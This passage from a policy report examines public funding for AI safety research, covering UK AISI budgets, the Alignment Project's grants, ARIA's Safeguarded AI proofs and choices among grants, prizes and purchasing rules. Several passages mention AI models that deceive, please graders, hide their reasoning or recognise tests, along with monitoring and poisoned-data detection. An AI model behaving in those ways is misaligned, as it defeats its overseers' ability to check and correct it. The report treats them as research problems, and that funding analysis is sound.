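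In October 2025, the government planned a budget for the institute of £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The £60 million (about $80 million) is at most £600,000 per technical employee, and it has to cover computing power, other staff and grants as well as pay. The earlier estimate for frontier companies assumed $2 million (about £1.5 million) per researcher.

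A year later the government changed its mind and promised UK AISI an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 24 October 2026). That is about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The increase is part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

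HM Treasury announced the £120 million without saying how many years it covers. If UK AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. HM Treasury also didn't say how much would go to outside researchers. The institute's own staff already do all three things the money is meant for, so it could spend the whole sum in-house.

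### How much reaches outside researchers?

The institute's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offers universities and nonprofits, in Britain or abroad, £50,000 to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Its topics include adversarial robustness, since it covers attacks that manipulate AI systems or bypass their safeguards. An earlier scheme from the institute supports 20 projects on risks that arise when AI spreads through areas such as finance, healthcare and energy.

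In the Challenge Fund's rules, set out in *Grants*, the AI Security Institute asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the additionality test described earlier, but every applicant knows to claim that their work meets it, and the institute can't easily check. The timetable is quick for a government. The institute aims to shortlist applicants within two to four weeks, work with them on a full application for about two more, and decide within another four.

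Grant holders normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. A university can wait for the money, but a small nonprofit has to cover a month's wages before it can claim them back. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. They worry about spreading its technical staff, its most important asset, too thin. They would rather it lend ARIA its technical expertise and develop research agendas with ARIA on neglected subjects, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they have done.

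The worry is reasonable because good grants take up the time of the agency's own researchers. In UK AISI's largest scheme, for example, a member of its alignment team can discuss ideas with grantees throughout a project. If each researcher supported six projects, 60 projects would occupy ten people, or up to a tenth of the technical staff. But those people would also learn what outsiders are finding, and an agency with no alignment researchers of its own would struggle to tell a good proposal from a fashionable one. UK AISI would keep most of the benefit if it chose and advised projects while another body handled contracts and payments.

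### The Alignment Project

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project. In July 2025 the UK government announced over £15 million for it in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The backers included ARIA, UKRI (the public research funder), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

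The British fund started with about $20 million, which was a lot for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The fund's starting amount is small compared with the $160 million grant that a single nonprofit, Resolution, now has.

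OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and investment funds joined in February 2026. They helped bring the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed them in depth. The other teams, about 700 of them, did not have to write a full proposal. UK AISI funded 60 projects in eight countries, about 7% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist.

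The process took less than seven months from launch to awards. Nonprofits and researchers abroad, who can't lead an AI Forge project, could also apply. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the 60 projects share the full £27 million, the average is £450,000, but some of that may be computing credits rather than cash.

Applicants had to address one of two questions that the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists. The first is how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they may try to (control in the narrow sense), and the second is how to design systems that don't try (alignment). Interpretability research can qualify if it helps with either.

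LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. The system also tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, which might have helped the invoice agent with its fake statement. People's ability to follow the system's reasoning depends heavily on whether the exchange includes the important steps, which current models can leave out.

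Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Part of their work is on what an AI system should remember. A company can erase an agent's memory of a test, which an employer can't do with a worker's memory of an inspection, and the team wants to know when doing so would improve the agent's behaviour. The results could help people design tests that agents don't learn to recognise. However, a model can also learn the signs of a test during training, and erasing an agent's notes won't remove what it learned that way.

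**Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters. Many sets of parameters can score equally well in training, and researchers can't predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, to reach each set with a known probability. Suppose one set makes a model pursue its user's aims, while an equally high-scoring one makes it please the grader. A developer who knew the odds of reaching each could try to change them. The team still has to show that the method works at a meaningful scale and that predictability gives developers this sort of control.

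Even the fastest teams have had less than ten months, so it is too early to judge the projects. But they suggest that the fund is reaching people beyond the usual AI safety researchers. Public money that persuades an economist or a physicist to work on alignment adds to the supply of researchers instead of competing for the few already in the field. Systems that are safe by design were also among the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

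In February the UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026 (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), but it didn't happen. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. More than 700 unsuccessful teams therefore have no obvious date to reapply, and a professor can hardly promise a doctoral student three years' work based on a possible future scheme. A quarter of the new £120 million would pay for another round of the same size without any company money.

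### Does company money compromise the research?

Some of the companies whose models need scrutiny help fund the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. If OpenAI had withdrawn, the fund could still have supported about 48 of the 60 projects at the average grant size. The programme therefore has some protection, because no single company could have closed it by withdrawing.

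UK AISI also ran the selection, using expert reviewers and a moderation board. But the project's advisers have ties to the field's main organizations. They include Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also an adviser, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, and advisers can step aside when their own interests come up. UK AISI didn't say in its announcement whether they had done so, but it could easily publish its rules for these cases.

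OpenAI's research vice-president, Mia Glaese, said that alignment needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". There is no sign that any donor has interfered with a result. The more likely danger is that awkward questions never get funded. None of the three projects above is designed to show that a particular company's safeguards fail. A fund that depended on company goodwill might make the same selection, though these may simply be good projects on other subjects. It would be more reassuring if the fund supported a team trying to defeat OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring, with a guaranteed right to publish.

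Donated credits can also steer research, because researchers can spend model credits only on the donor's models. Amazon's cloud credits are less restrictive, since a team can use them to run open models from any developer. Model credits may cost the donor much less than their list price.

UK AISI depends on companies far more for access to their models than for money, and it has no legal power to require that access. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, news emerged that the White House had asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A law requiring access would make the institute more independent than returning OpenAI's £5.6 million would.

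Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the donations to questions about digital sovereignty, or how far a country relies on foreign technology. The October package has made those questions more pressing. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic are to support with up to £200 million in model credits. Although this isn't alignment research, a government that relies so heavily on two companies may hesitate to publish a damaging test of their models.

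### Safeguarded AI: proofs about a model of the world

ARIA, which funds high-risk research, runs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's researchers want to prove that a system is safe in every situation within a stated description of the world, rather than rely on repeated tests that may be unrealistic. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a world model sets out how the surroundings behave, including what is uncertain, and a specification defines what counts as safe. A proof certificate is a quickly checked argument that a particular controller will meet the specification in that world model.

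Suppose an AI controller is draining a tank that overflows at level 10. In the world model, the level falls by one each minute with probability 2/3 and rises by one with probability 1/3, and the job ends when the tank is empty. The specification requires the chance of an overflow to be below 1%. The certificate could be a danger score for each level *x*:

*V*(*x*) = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰

The score is 1 at level 10, where the tank overflows. It doubles when the level rises by one and halves when the level falls by one, so the average score a minute later is

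⅓ × 2*V*(*x*) + ⅔ × ½*V*(*x*) = *V*(*x*)

If the score is never negative and its average never goes up, the chance of ever reaching 1 can't be greater than the starting score. At level 3, the score is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%, so the controller meets the specification. (The exact chance is 0.7%.) A simple program can check this argument, so nobody has to understand the controller or trust the person or AI system that came up with the score. Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. An ARIA project at the University of Birmingham develops certificates of this kind for more complicated specifications.

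Sceptics object that such a proof is only as reliable as the world model. If a valve is partly blocked and the level is as likely to rise as to fall, the real chance of an overflow from level 3 is 30%. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but the model it relies on doesn't match the real tank.

ARIA's answer is a deliberately cautious world model, which allows for more than the real system can do, but a very cautious model can make it impossible to prove anything useful. In the example, the model might allow any chance of a rise up to 40%. The best score of the same form then guarantees only that the chance of an overflow is below 5.9%, which is too weak to meet the 1% specification. The engineers would have to improve the controller, start from a lower level or learn more about the valve.

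The specification can be wrong too. For the invoice agent, somebody would have to define a valid invoice mathematically and describe everything a fraudster might send. "Never pay an account that a person has not approved" is much easier to state and prove, but an ordinary payment system can already enforce that rule. Proofs seem most promising where the system's environment is well understood, as with electrical equipment, or consists mostly of code.

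When ARIA launched the programme in 2024, it planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI agents' actions in critical settings. ARIA now says it aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls. It is taking applications for work on cybersecurity.

The original plan would have limited what an AI agent could do. The current plan uses some of the same tools, but has AI agents make other systems harder to break. This would help even if some of those agents were untrustworthy, because a simple checker can reject a bad proof. AI's rapid progress in mathematics favours the current plan, since proofs that once took specialists months may come to take little effort, but it doesn't make a world model any more accurate. Secure software also limits only the damage a misaligned agent can do, and doesn't reveal what the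 agent is trying to do.

ARIA has spread its theory grants across many small teams, including universities, nonprofits and independent researchers. Some of their projects continue, but ARIA lists several as closed, including one on learning theory for AI safety. Some of the closed projects may simply have finished. ARIA is unusually open about stopping work, and its chair writes in the *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* of the need to "redirect funding when things don’t work out". Being ready to stop work is sensible for a programme that may fail, but it makes ARIA a risky source of income for a small team.

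Safeguarded AI costs £59 million, about as much as a year of UK AISI's planned budget and more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. ARIA can afford to continue it, since DSIT plans to raise ARIA's total budget from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30. Public funding also makes sense because a common language for writing world models is most valuable if everyone can use it.

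### Why national totals are hard to compare

Other governments have announced money too, but their figures cover different things. Some pay for a whole institute, and others for grants or contracts.

| Programme | Stated amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million a year, plus £120 million | Staff, testing, research and grants |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Grants and other support, partly from companies and donors |
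| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical tools and their applications |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | The institute and its research |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Setting up and running the institute |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Research on trustworthy digital technology, including AI |
| European Commission contracts | About €9 million | Technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose AI |

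Adding these amounts together would be a mistake because the Alignment Project's £27 million includes contributions from Canada, Australia and UK public bodies, so some money could be counted twice. The programmes also have different aims. Singapore set up its centre in 2022 for a wider purpose and made it the national AI safety institute two years later. The European Commission invited bids for its contracts in 2025 because it needed expert help to enforce the EU's AI Act. Its contractors may advance the research, for example by developing a better test for loss of control, but the Commission mainly wants to find out whether particular models comply with the law.

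The name of a program or institute also doesn't show how much interpretability, robustness or control research it funds. China's National Natural Science Foundation has issued calls under a plan for explainable and general-purpose AI methods, which includes interpretability along with a lot of research on making AI more capable. Japan and South Korea set up AI safety institutes in 2024, but the staff of such institutes may spend most of their time writing guidance or testing products instead of doing new research.

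In Britain, UKRI's budget for all kinds of AI research will rise from £143 million in 2026-27 to £397 million in 2029-30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*. Here too, the total doesn't show how much will go to interpretability, robustness and control. If the share were 5%, it would be almost £20 million in the final year. The October package also includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend computer networks. That could make the country safer without making the agents any harder to fool. An £11 million fund for AI assurance is more relevant, but it is meant to develop an industry of independent testers as well as new techniques.

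Actual spending may also differ from budget plans. DSIT warns that its published figures are only a guide, because it may move money between years or take it from programmes that fall behind. A fair comparison would need to show how much each country paid out in a year, how much of that went to research on these problems, and how much of that research took place outside government. UK AISI could start by publishing its spending on grants separately from its spending on staff and computing power.

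### Paying for research together

Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia jointly fund the Alignment Project with companies and philanthropists. Canada takes part through its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that runs programmes across universities.

Pooling money lets Canada and Australia draw on UK AISI's alignment researchers to judge proposals instead of each hiring a team, which matters because specialists are scarce. Researchers can apply once to a larger fund. Reviewers also see applications from 42 countries together, so they are more likely to notice when two teams propose the same experiment.

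National governments usually want their money to support researchers at home, which can keep a joint fund from choosing the best projects. If three countries each contribute £5 million and insist on getting it back in grants, the fund is little more than three national programmes that share an application process. A compromise would be to guarantee each country's researchers half of its contribution and award the rest, £7.5 million in this example, to the best remaining proposals from anywhere.

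Joint funding also creates a single point of failure. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, so when the second round did not take place, foreign applicants lost their chance along with British ones. The institute may reasonably have judged testing new models more urgent than reading another 800 applications. The partners could protect the fund by taking turns to run a round, with Canada organising one year and Australia the next, but each would need to employ a few people who can judge the proposals.

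## Which ways of funding fit which problems?

AI Forge and the Alignment Project fund research teams while they work, whether or not the work succeeds. A government can also pay only for results, promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or set rules that make companies pay for the research. These approaches differ mainly in who chooses the goal, who loses money if the research fails, and when the money arrives.

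| Instrument | Who sets the goal | Who loses if the work fails | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The applicant, within the funder's topic | The funder | Before or during the work |
| Long grant to a person | The researcher | The funder | Over five years or more |
| ARPA-style programme | A programme manager | The funder, up to the next milestone | In stages |
| Prize or contest | The funder | The competitors | After success |
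| Advance market commitment | The funder | The developer | As customers take the product |
| Independent research organisation | Its founders and the funder | The funder | Over several years, often by milestone |
| Purchasing rule | The buying agency | The supplier | On sale |

### Small grants and large ones

For a project grant, the funder announces a topic, researchers propose projects, reviewers rank the proposals, and the winners receive money to cover their costs. The effects of such grants are hard to judge because the winners were probably stronger than the losers to begin with.

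Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying US Energy Department grants to small energy firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so firms just above and just below the cut-off should have been alike apart from the money. A first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell reports that a $150,000 grant raised this chance from 10% to 19%, and the share of firms earning revenue from 52% to 63%.

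The effect on patents is less certain. The National Academies cite the 2017 study as finding an increase of at least 30% in patents weighted by citations, while Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, estimates an increase of about 250%. Each award a firm had already won reduced the effect by about 20%.

Second-stage grants of up to $1 million achieved much less per dollar. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for one, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research. Those firms were disproportionately likely to have found private investors, so the larger grants went to a weaker group. Howell advised moving money from large, late grants to a greater number of small, early ones, and from regular winners to newcomers.

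The officials' rankings also didn't predict which firms would do well. If reviewers of AI research proposals are no better at this, a funder with £3 million might learn more from fifteen grants of £200,000 than from two of £1.5 million, provided £200,000 is enough to test an idea.

Howell's results apply best to start-ups that sell AI testing or monitoring. The grants worked because firms used them to build prototypes they could show to investors. This doesn't help a professor who publishes a free test for deceptive models, because the professor isn't seeking investment. The 2014 version of the paper also found little sign that knowledge spread from the winners to other inventors, yet spreading knowledge is the main reason to fund open safety research.

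How narrowly a funder defines the topic also matters. The US Air Force used to run competitions on narrow subjects, such as a replacement for one kind of silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also let firms propose anything they thought it would need. Winning an open competition made a firm's technology more likely to enter military use and increased its patents and its chance of raising venture capital, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these. These results may not apply to AI Forge, because its challenges are much broader than the Air Force's narrow topics and its applicants are universities. But DARPA could cheaply try the open approach by reserving one award per cycle for a problem that isn't on its list.

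### Paying people for longer

A funder can choose a researcher rather than a project, and let that person choose the problems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, does this with biomedical scientists. It appoints them for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, mostly funds defined projects and looks for results when scientists apply to renew a grant.

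*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, adjusting for differences in their earlier records. The Institute's scientists published 39% more papers as a result of their appointments, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before.

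The charity may have spotted promise that the scientists' earlier records didn't show, and it also gave them generous budgets, so patience may not explain the whole difference. Still, the extra hits and extra flops are what one would expect from people taking more risks.

Among the AI problems, this kind of grant best suits the search for a full account of how networks work, because nobody can say what a team should have found after twelve months. It is also less likely than a five-year project grant to produce results too late, because the researcher can drop a problem that a new model has made irrelevant. But the charity chose people with long records in an established science, whereas a funder of AI control research would have to choose people who have worked on the subject for only two or three years.

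Researchers who lose public money often turn to companies, and that changes what they produce. Howell and colleagues found that researchers at 22 American universities published less, especially basic research, and were twice as likely to be named as inventors on patents when federal funding in their fields fell. This is probably because company contracts give the company rights to the results. An interpretability researcher who moves from a public grant to company money might stay productive but share less.

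### Managers who can change course

DARPA and its imitators hire technical specialists as programme managers for three to five years and give them unusual power. Each manager looks for a research gap, designs a programme to fill it, picks the teams and sets their milestones. Teams that miss a milestone may lose the rest of their money. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes about 100 such managers at DARPA overseeing $3 billion a year.

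DARPA's reputation rests on successes such as the internet and GPS, but these are weak evidence that its way of funding research works. One success of that size can justify many failures, so a fair evaluation would have to count the failures and wait decades. DARPA has also let very few academics into its archives.

Better data come from ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version. Outside experts score every proposal, but the programme director can ignore the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined proposals from 2009 to 2015 and found that about half of the funded projects had been chosen despite low scores. Directors liked proposals on which the experts disagreed, particularly if at least one was enthusiastic. A panel that averages scores would prefer a proposal with four 4s to one with two 5s and two 2s, but a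 director might well choose the second.

The low-scoring projects that directors funded did as well as the others on short-term measures such as publications and patents. This suggests that letting directors overrule reviewers does little harm. The results don't show that directors find more breakthroughs, and nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have turned out.

This way of funding suits problems whose definition keeps changing, such as testing agents that may recognise they are being tested. A programme manager can drop a benchmark soon after a new AI model solves it, while a grant holder may have promised to finish it. The weakness is that a programme depends on one person's judgment. AI Forge has copied the milestones and short projects, but a governing council selects what to fund. This protects it from one manager's bad judgment but may make it harder to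 back a proposal that divides opinion.

### What a prize has to be worth

With a prize, the funder publishes a target and a test, competitors pay for their own work, and the funder pays whoever passes. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got further than eight miles, and DARPA did not award the prize. The next year it offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished a similar course.

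Suppose a team would have to spend £3 million developing a way to detect poisoned models and has a 20% chance of success. A prize of *P* is worth 0.2 × *P* to the team on average, so the team breaks even when

0.2 × *P* = £3 million, or *P* = £15 million

The prize therefore has to be above £15 million, even before allowing for risk. The team has an 80% chance of losing the whole £3 million, which could bankrupt a small nonprofit. If it wants an average profit of £1 million for taking that risk, the prize has to be £20 million.

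If a team has a one-in-five chance of winning, a £15 million prize costs the funder £3 million on average, the same as a grant. A £20 million prize would cost £4 million. Prizes are not a cheap way to buy research, because they move the risk from a government, which can easily bear it, to competitors who want to be paid for bearing it.

Competition raises the break-even prize further. If five such teams enter, their chances of success are independent, and a winner is drawn at random if more than one succeeds, there is a 67% chance that somebody wins. But each team's own chance of winning falls to about 13%, so the break-even prize rises to £22.3 million. The funder would pay £15 million on average, the same as five grants would have cost.

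Prizes discourage teams that doubt their own chances. A team that privately puts its chances at 2% may still apply for a £3 million grant and tell the reviewers 20%. A £20 million prize has an expected value of only £400,000 to that team, so it won't enter. The funder also doesn't have to guess which method will work. But universities rarely have £3 million to risk. If the funder paid half the costs in advance, the break-even prize for a single team would fall to £7.5 million, and more teams could afford to try.

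A prize also needs a test that is hard to cheat, since competitors have an incentive to look for its weaknesses. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest on detecting deception by language models, in which red teams attack and blue teams try to find the deceptive behaviour without being told what it is. Blue teams therefore can't tune their tools to known answers, which is the usual reason an impressive detector fails in practice. The contest is open to academics and nonprofits, and its results will include research papers, so losing teams can still contribute.

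A team can still win a blinded contest by luck. If a contest asks teams to say whether each of 20 models is deceptive, and half of them are, a team that tosses a coin for each has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. With 30 such teams, there is a 47% chance that at least one does. An organiser should therefore test the leaders again on 20 new models before paying anyone. Even in a blinded contest, a model that a red team has trained to lie may be easier to catch than one that learned to lie on its own, so a winning tool would still need testing on failures that nobody planted.

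### Promising to buy

An advance market commitment is a promise to help pay for a product if somebody makes it and customers want it. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Manufacturers were reluctant to build enough capacity because these customers could pay so little, and because they feared buyers would force the price down once the factories existed.

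In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to solve this. A manufacturer that joined had to offer an agreed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, the donors added $3.50 to the price of roughly the first fifth of those doses. For example, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline each promised 30 million doses a year and could earn $225 million from the fund. If a company's vaccine had failed, or no country had ordered it, the company would have received nothing.

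By 2020, three companies had developed suitable vaccines and more than 150 million children had received them. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped design the scheme, and two colleagues estimated the number of lives saved at 700,000. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those children would have got a vaccine anyway. The first two vaccines were already in late development before the scheme began. The scheme is therefore better evidence that guaranteed demand gets factories built than that it produces inventions.

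That limits its relevance to AI funders, because software needs no factories. Once a company has written a good monitor for AI agents, extra copies cost almost nothing to make. But companies still fear that nobody will buy. A government could promise to pay the seller £20,000 on top of the sale price for each of the first 1,000 licences for a monitor that catches 90% of planted harmful actions and wrongly flags fewer than one harmless action in 10,000. The promise would cost up to £20 million, and nothing if no monitor qualified or no customer bought one.

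A government that commits in advance to pay for an AI monitor would find it difficult to specify what the monitor must do. Vaccine makers could rely on clinical trials, which regulators already accepted as evidence. A monitor that meets the target in 2027 may fail against the agents of 2028, and the government would still owe the money. The commitment would need a test that changes every year and an independent body to run it, but each change would make payment less certain and the commitment less valuable to the developer.

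### Organisations built for one job

Some work is too large for a professor's group and not profitable enough for a company. A focused research organisation hires a full-time team to do one such job, like building a dataset or a tool for a whole field. *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these organisations have raised over $100 million from philanthropists since 2020.

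The US government is now trying the idea on a larger scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes the NSF's X-Labs, which offer up to $1.5 billion in funding structured around milestones. It credits earlier organisations with the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets and a 27-fold cut in the cost of studying proteins. The results are impressive, but the Federation has promoted the model since 2020, and a funder can't learn from a list of successes how often such organisations fail.

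The obvious job for a permanent organisation in AI safety is maintaining shared tests. Every few months, someone has to plant new faults in new models, keep the answers secret and check the results. Doctoral students get little credit for repeating this work, but a staff of 15 could do it. The organisation might keep defending its test after the field has outgrown it, so the funder should set a closing date and require the staff to justify any extension.

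### Making buyers and developers create the demand

The Federation of American Scientists memo on interpretability recommends using many of these instruments at once, including grants, prizes, advance market commitments and tax credits. It also recommends that agencies form research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Government specialists would help look for weaknesses that matter to national security, and the researchers would then use interpretability tools to fix them. This could give outsiders a real problem and system to work on, which a cash grant doesn't provide.

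Tax credits look like the weakest option. Howell and colleagues found that American tax credits for people who invest in start-ups raised the number of such investments by about 18% but didn't appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs. This was partly because investors claimed the credits for deals they would have made anyway. A credit for interpretability research would encourage the same behaviour, since an AI company could relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability research.

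The memo's purchasing proposal is more promising. When buying systems for high-stakes work, agencies would favor interpretable ones by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. Suppose one supplier offers an opaque system for $10 million, another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million, and a serious failure of either would cost the agency $5 million. If the chance of failure is 30% with the first system and 5% with the second, the expected costs are $11.5 million and $11.25 million, so the agency should buy the second. If interpretability only cuts the chance to 15%, the second system's expected cost is $11.75 million and the agency should buy the first.

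Nobody can yet estimate those percentages well, or rank suppliers' interpretability efforts as the rule would require. An agency could start sooner with a narrower rule that requires a supplier to keep complete records of an agent's actions and to let an outsider replay them after a failure. The agency can check both requirements without deciding how interpretable the model is.

A duty on developers applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on who the customer is. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).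 The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors should therefore be hired a month before the standards they might audit against are in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

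Even so, the promise creates a customer for research that had none. An auditor judging whether a company's monitor works needs cases with known answers, attackers who adapt and a way to tell whether the model recognised the test. If each of the six companies spent $20 million a year on audits, and the auditors put a tenth of that into better methods, research would receive $12 million a year of private money, which is within the range estimated earlier for AI Forge.

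In the first year, though, auditors hired in a few weeks will have to use whatever methods exist. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions an auditing standard that the start-up AIUC released last year after consulting AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms. Using it would be quick, but a standard developed with corporate customers may concentrate on their worries, which may not include a model that hides its reasoning from its own developer. Public grants could fill that gap by paying for methods that any auditor may use, since auditing firms otherwise have reason to keep their best methods to themselves.

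A duty can also create demand for lenient audits, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor mainly wants to pass. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

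The six AI companies could adopt the same arrangement without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting a government body assign the auditors. Repeating a measurement is harder for AI than for smoke because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. But a second auditor could at least rerun the first one's tests.

### Matching the instrument to the gap

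The choice of funding depends largely on whether anyone can verify success, how long the work takes and whether anyone would buy the result. The table applies these questions to six of the gaps described earlier. The times are rough guesses.

| Gap | Can anyone verify success? | Time needed | Would anyone buy it? | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers for interpretability tools | Yes | A year, then upkeep | Perhaps auditors | Independent organisation |
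| A full account of how networks work | Not for years | 5–10 years | Not yet | Long grants to people |
| Detecting behaviour planted through poisoned data | Yes, if the organiser planted it | 1–3 years | Few customers | Small grants, then a blind contest |
| Safety tests that predict real behaviour | Only after release | 1–2 years per round | Auditors and regulators | ARPA-style programme, plus a duty to share records |
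| A common record of agents' components | Yes | 2–3 years | Yes, if large buyers require it | Grant for the format, then a purchasing rule |
| Defences against prompt injection | Yes, with attackers who adapt | Months | Yes | Purchasing rule |

Prizes look attractive for research on poisoned data because the organiser knows the right answers and customers won't pay for the work. But universities would need some money before they could compete, so small first grants would let perhaps twenty teams each try an idea. A contest could then test which ideas work on models the teams haven't seen.

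Predictive safety tests are badly needed but poorly suited to a prize. The organiser would have to wait a year or more to compare the predictions with an agent's record, and few teams could wait that long to be paid. A programme manager could pay teams as they work, compare early predictions with early incidents and change the task when a new kind of agent appears. The comparison would still depend on companies handing over the records, and money alone may not persuade them to do so.

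A grant for research on prompt injection would mostly pay for work that customers already finance. A government is itself a large customer, so it can use its contracts to ask suppliers for the results of tests by independent attackers, and let the suppliers decide how to improve those results.

### Noticing failure and stopping

Researchers rarely report that their own project has failed, especially if their salaries depend on it, so the funder needs evidence from somebody else. Before a project starts, the funder and the research team can agree on a test, a simple method that the new one has to beat, and a date. An outsider then runs both methods on cases the team hasn't seen.

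Suppose a funder supports ten projects that cost £3 million each and have a 20% chance of success. Funding them all to the end costs £30 million and produces two successes on average, or £15 million per success. Now suppose the funder tests each project after its first £1 million, and that 80% of the projects that would succeed pass, but only 30% of those that would fail do. Four projects pass on average, and the funder stops the other six. It spends £18 million and gets 1.6 successes, or about £11 million per success.

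The same rule does harm if the early test is uninformative. If half of the projects pass whether or not they would have succeeded, the funder spends £20 million and gets one success, which is worse than having no test. Because the rule depends on an informative test, the evidence for patient funding can be consistent with the evidence for active managers. Stopping early makes sense for a detector that should already beat a simple baseline, but much less sense for a theory of how networks learn.

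*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff often changed projects, usually the timetable, and reacted more to poor performance than to good. Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have contributed to the weaker results. The National Academies concluded that active management was important to ARPA-E but did not ensure success.

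Funders of AI research should also be able to stop a project when somebody else has solved the problem. If a company publishes a better defence six months into a grant, continuing the project adds nothing, however well the team is doing. A funder could check for this at every milestone and let a good team move to a new problem without reapplying.

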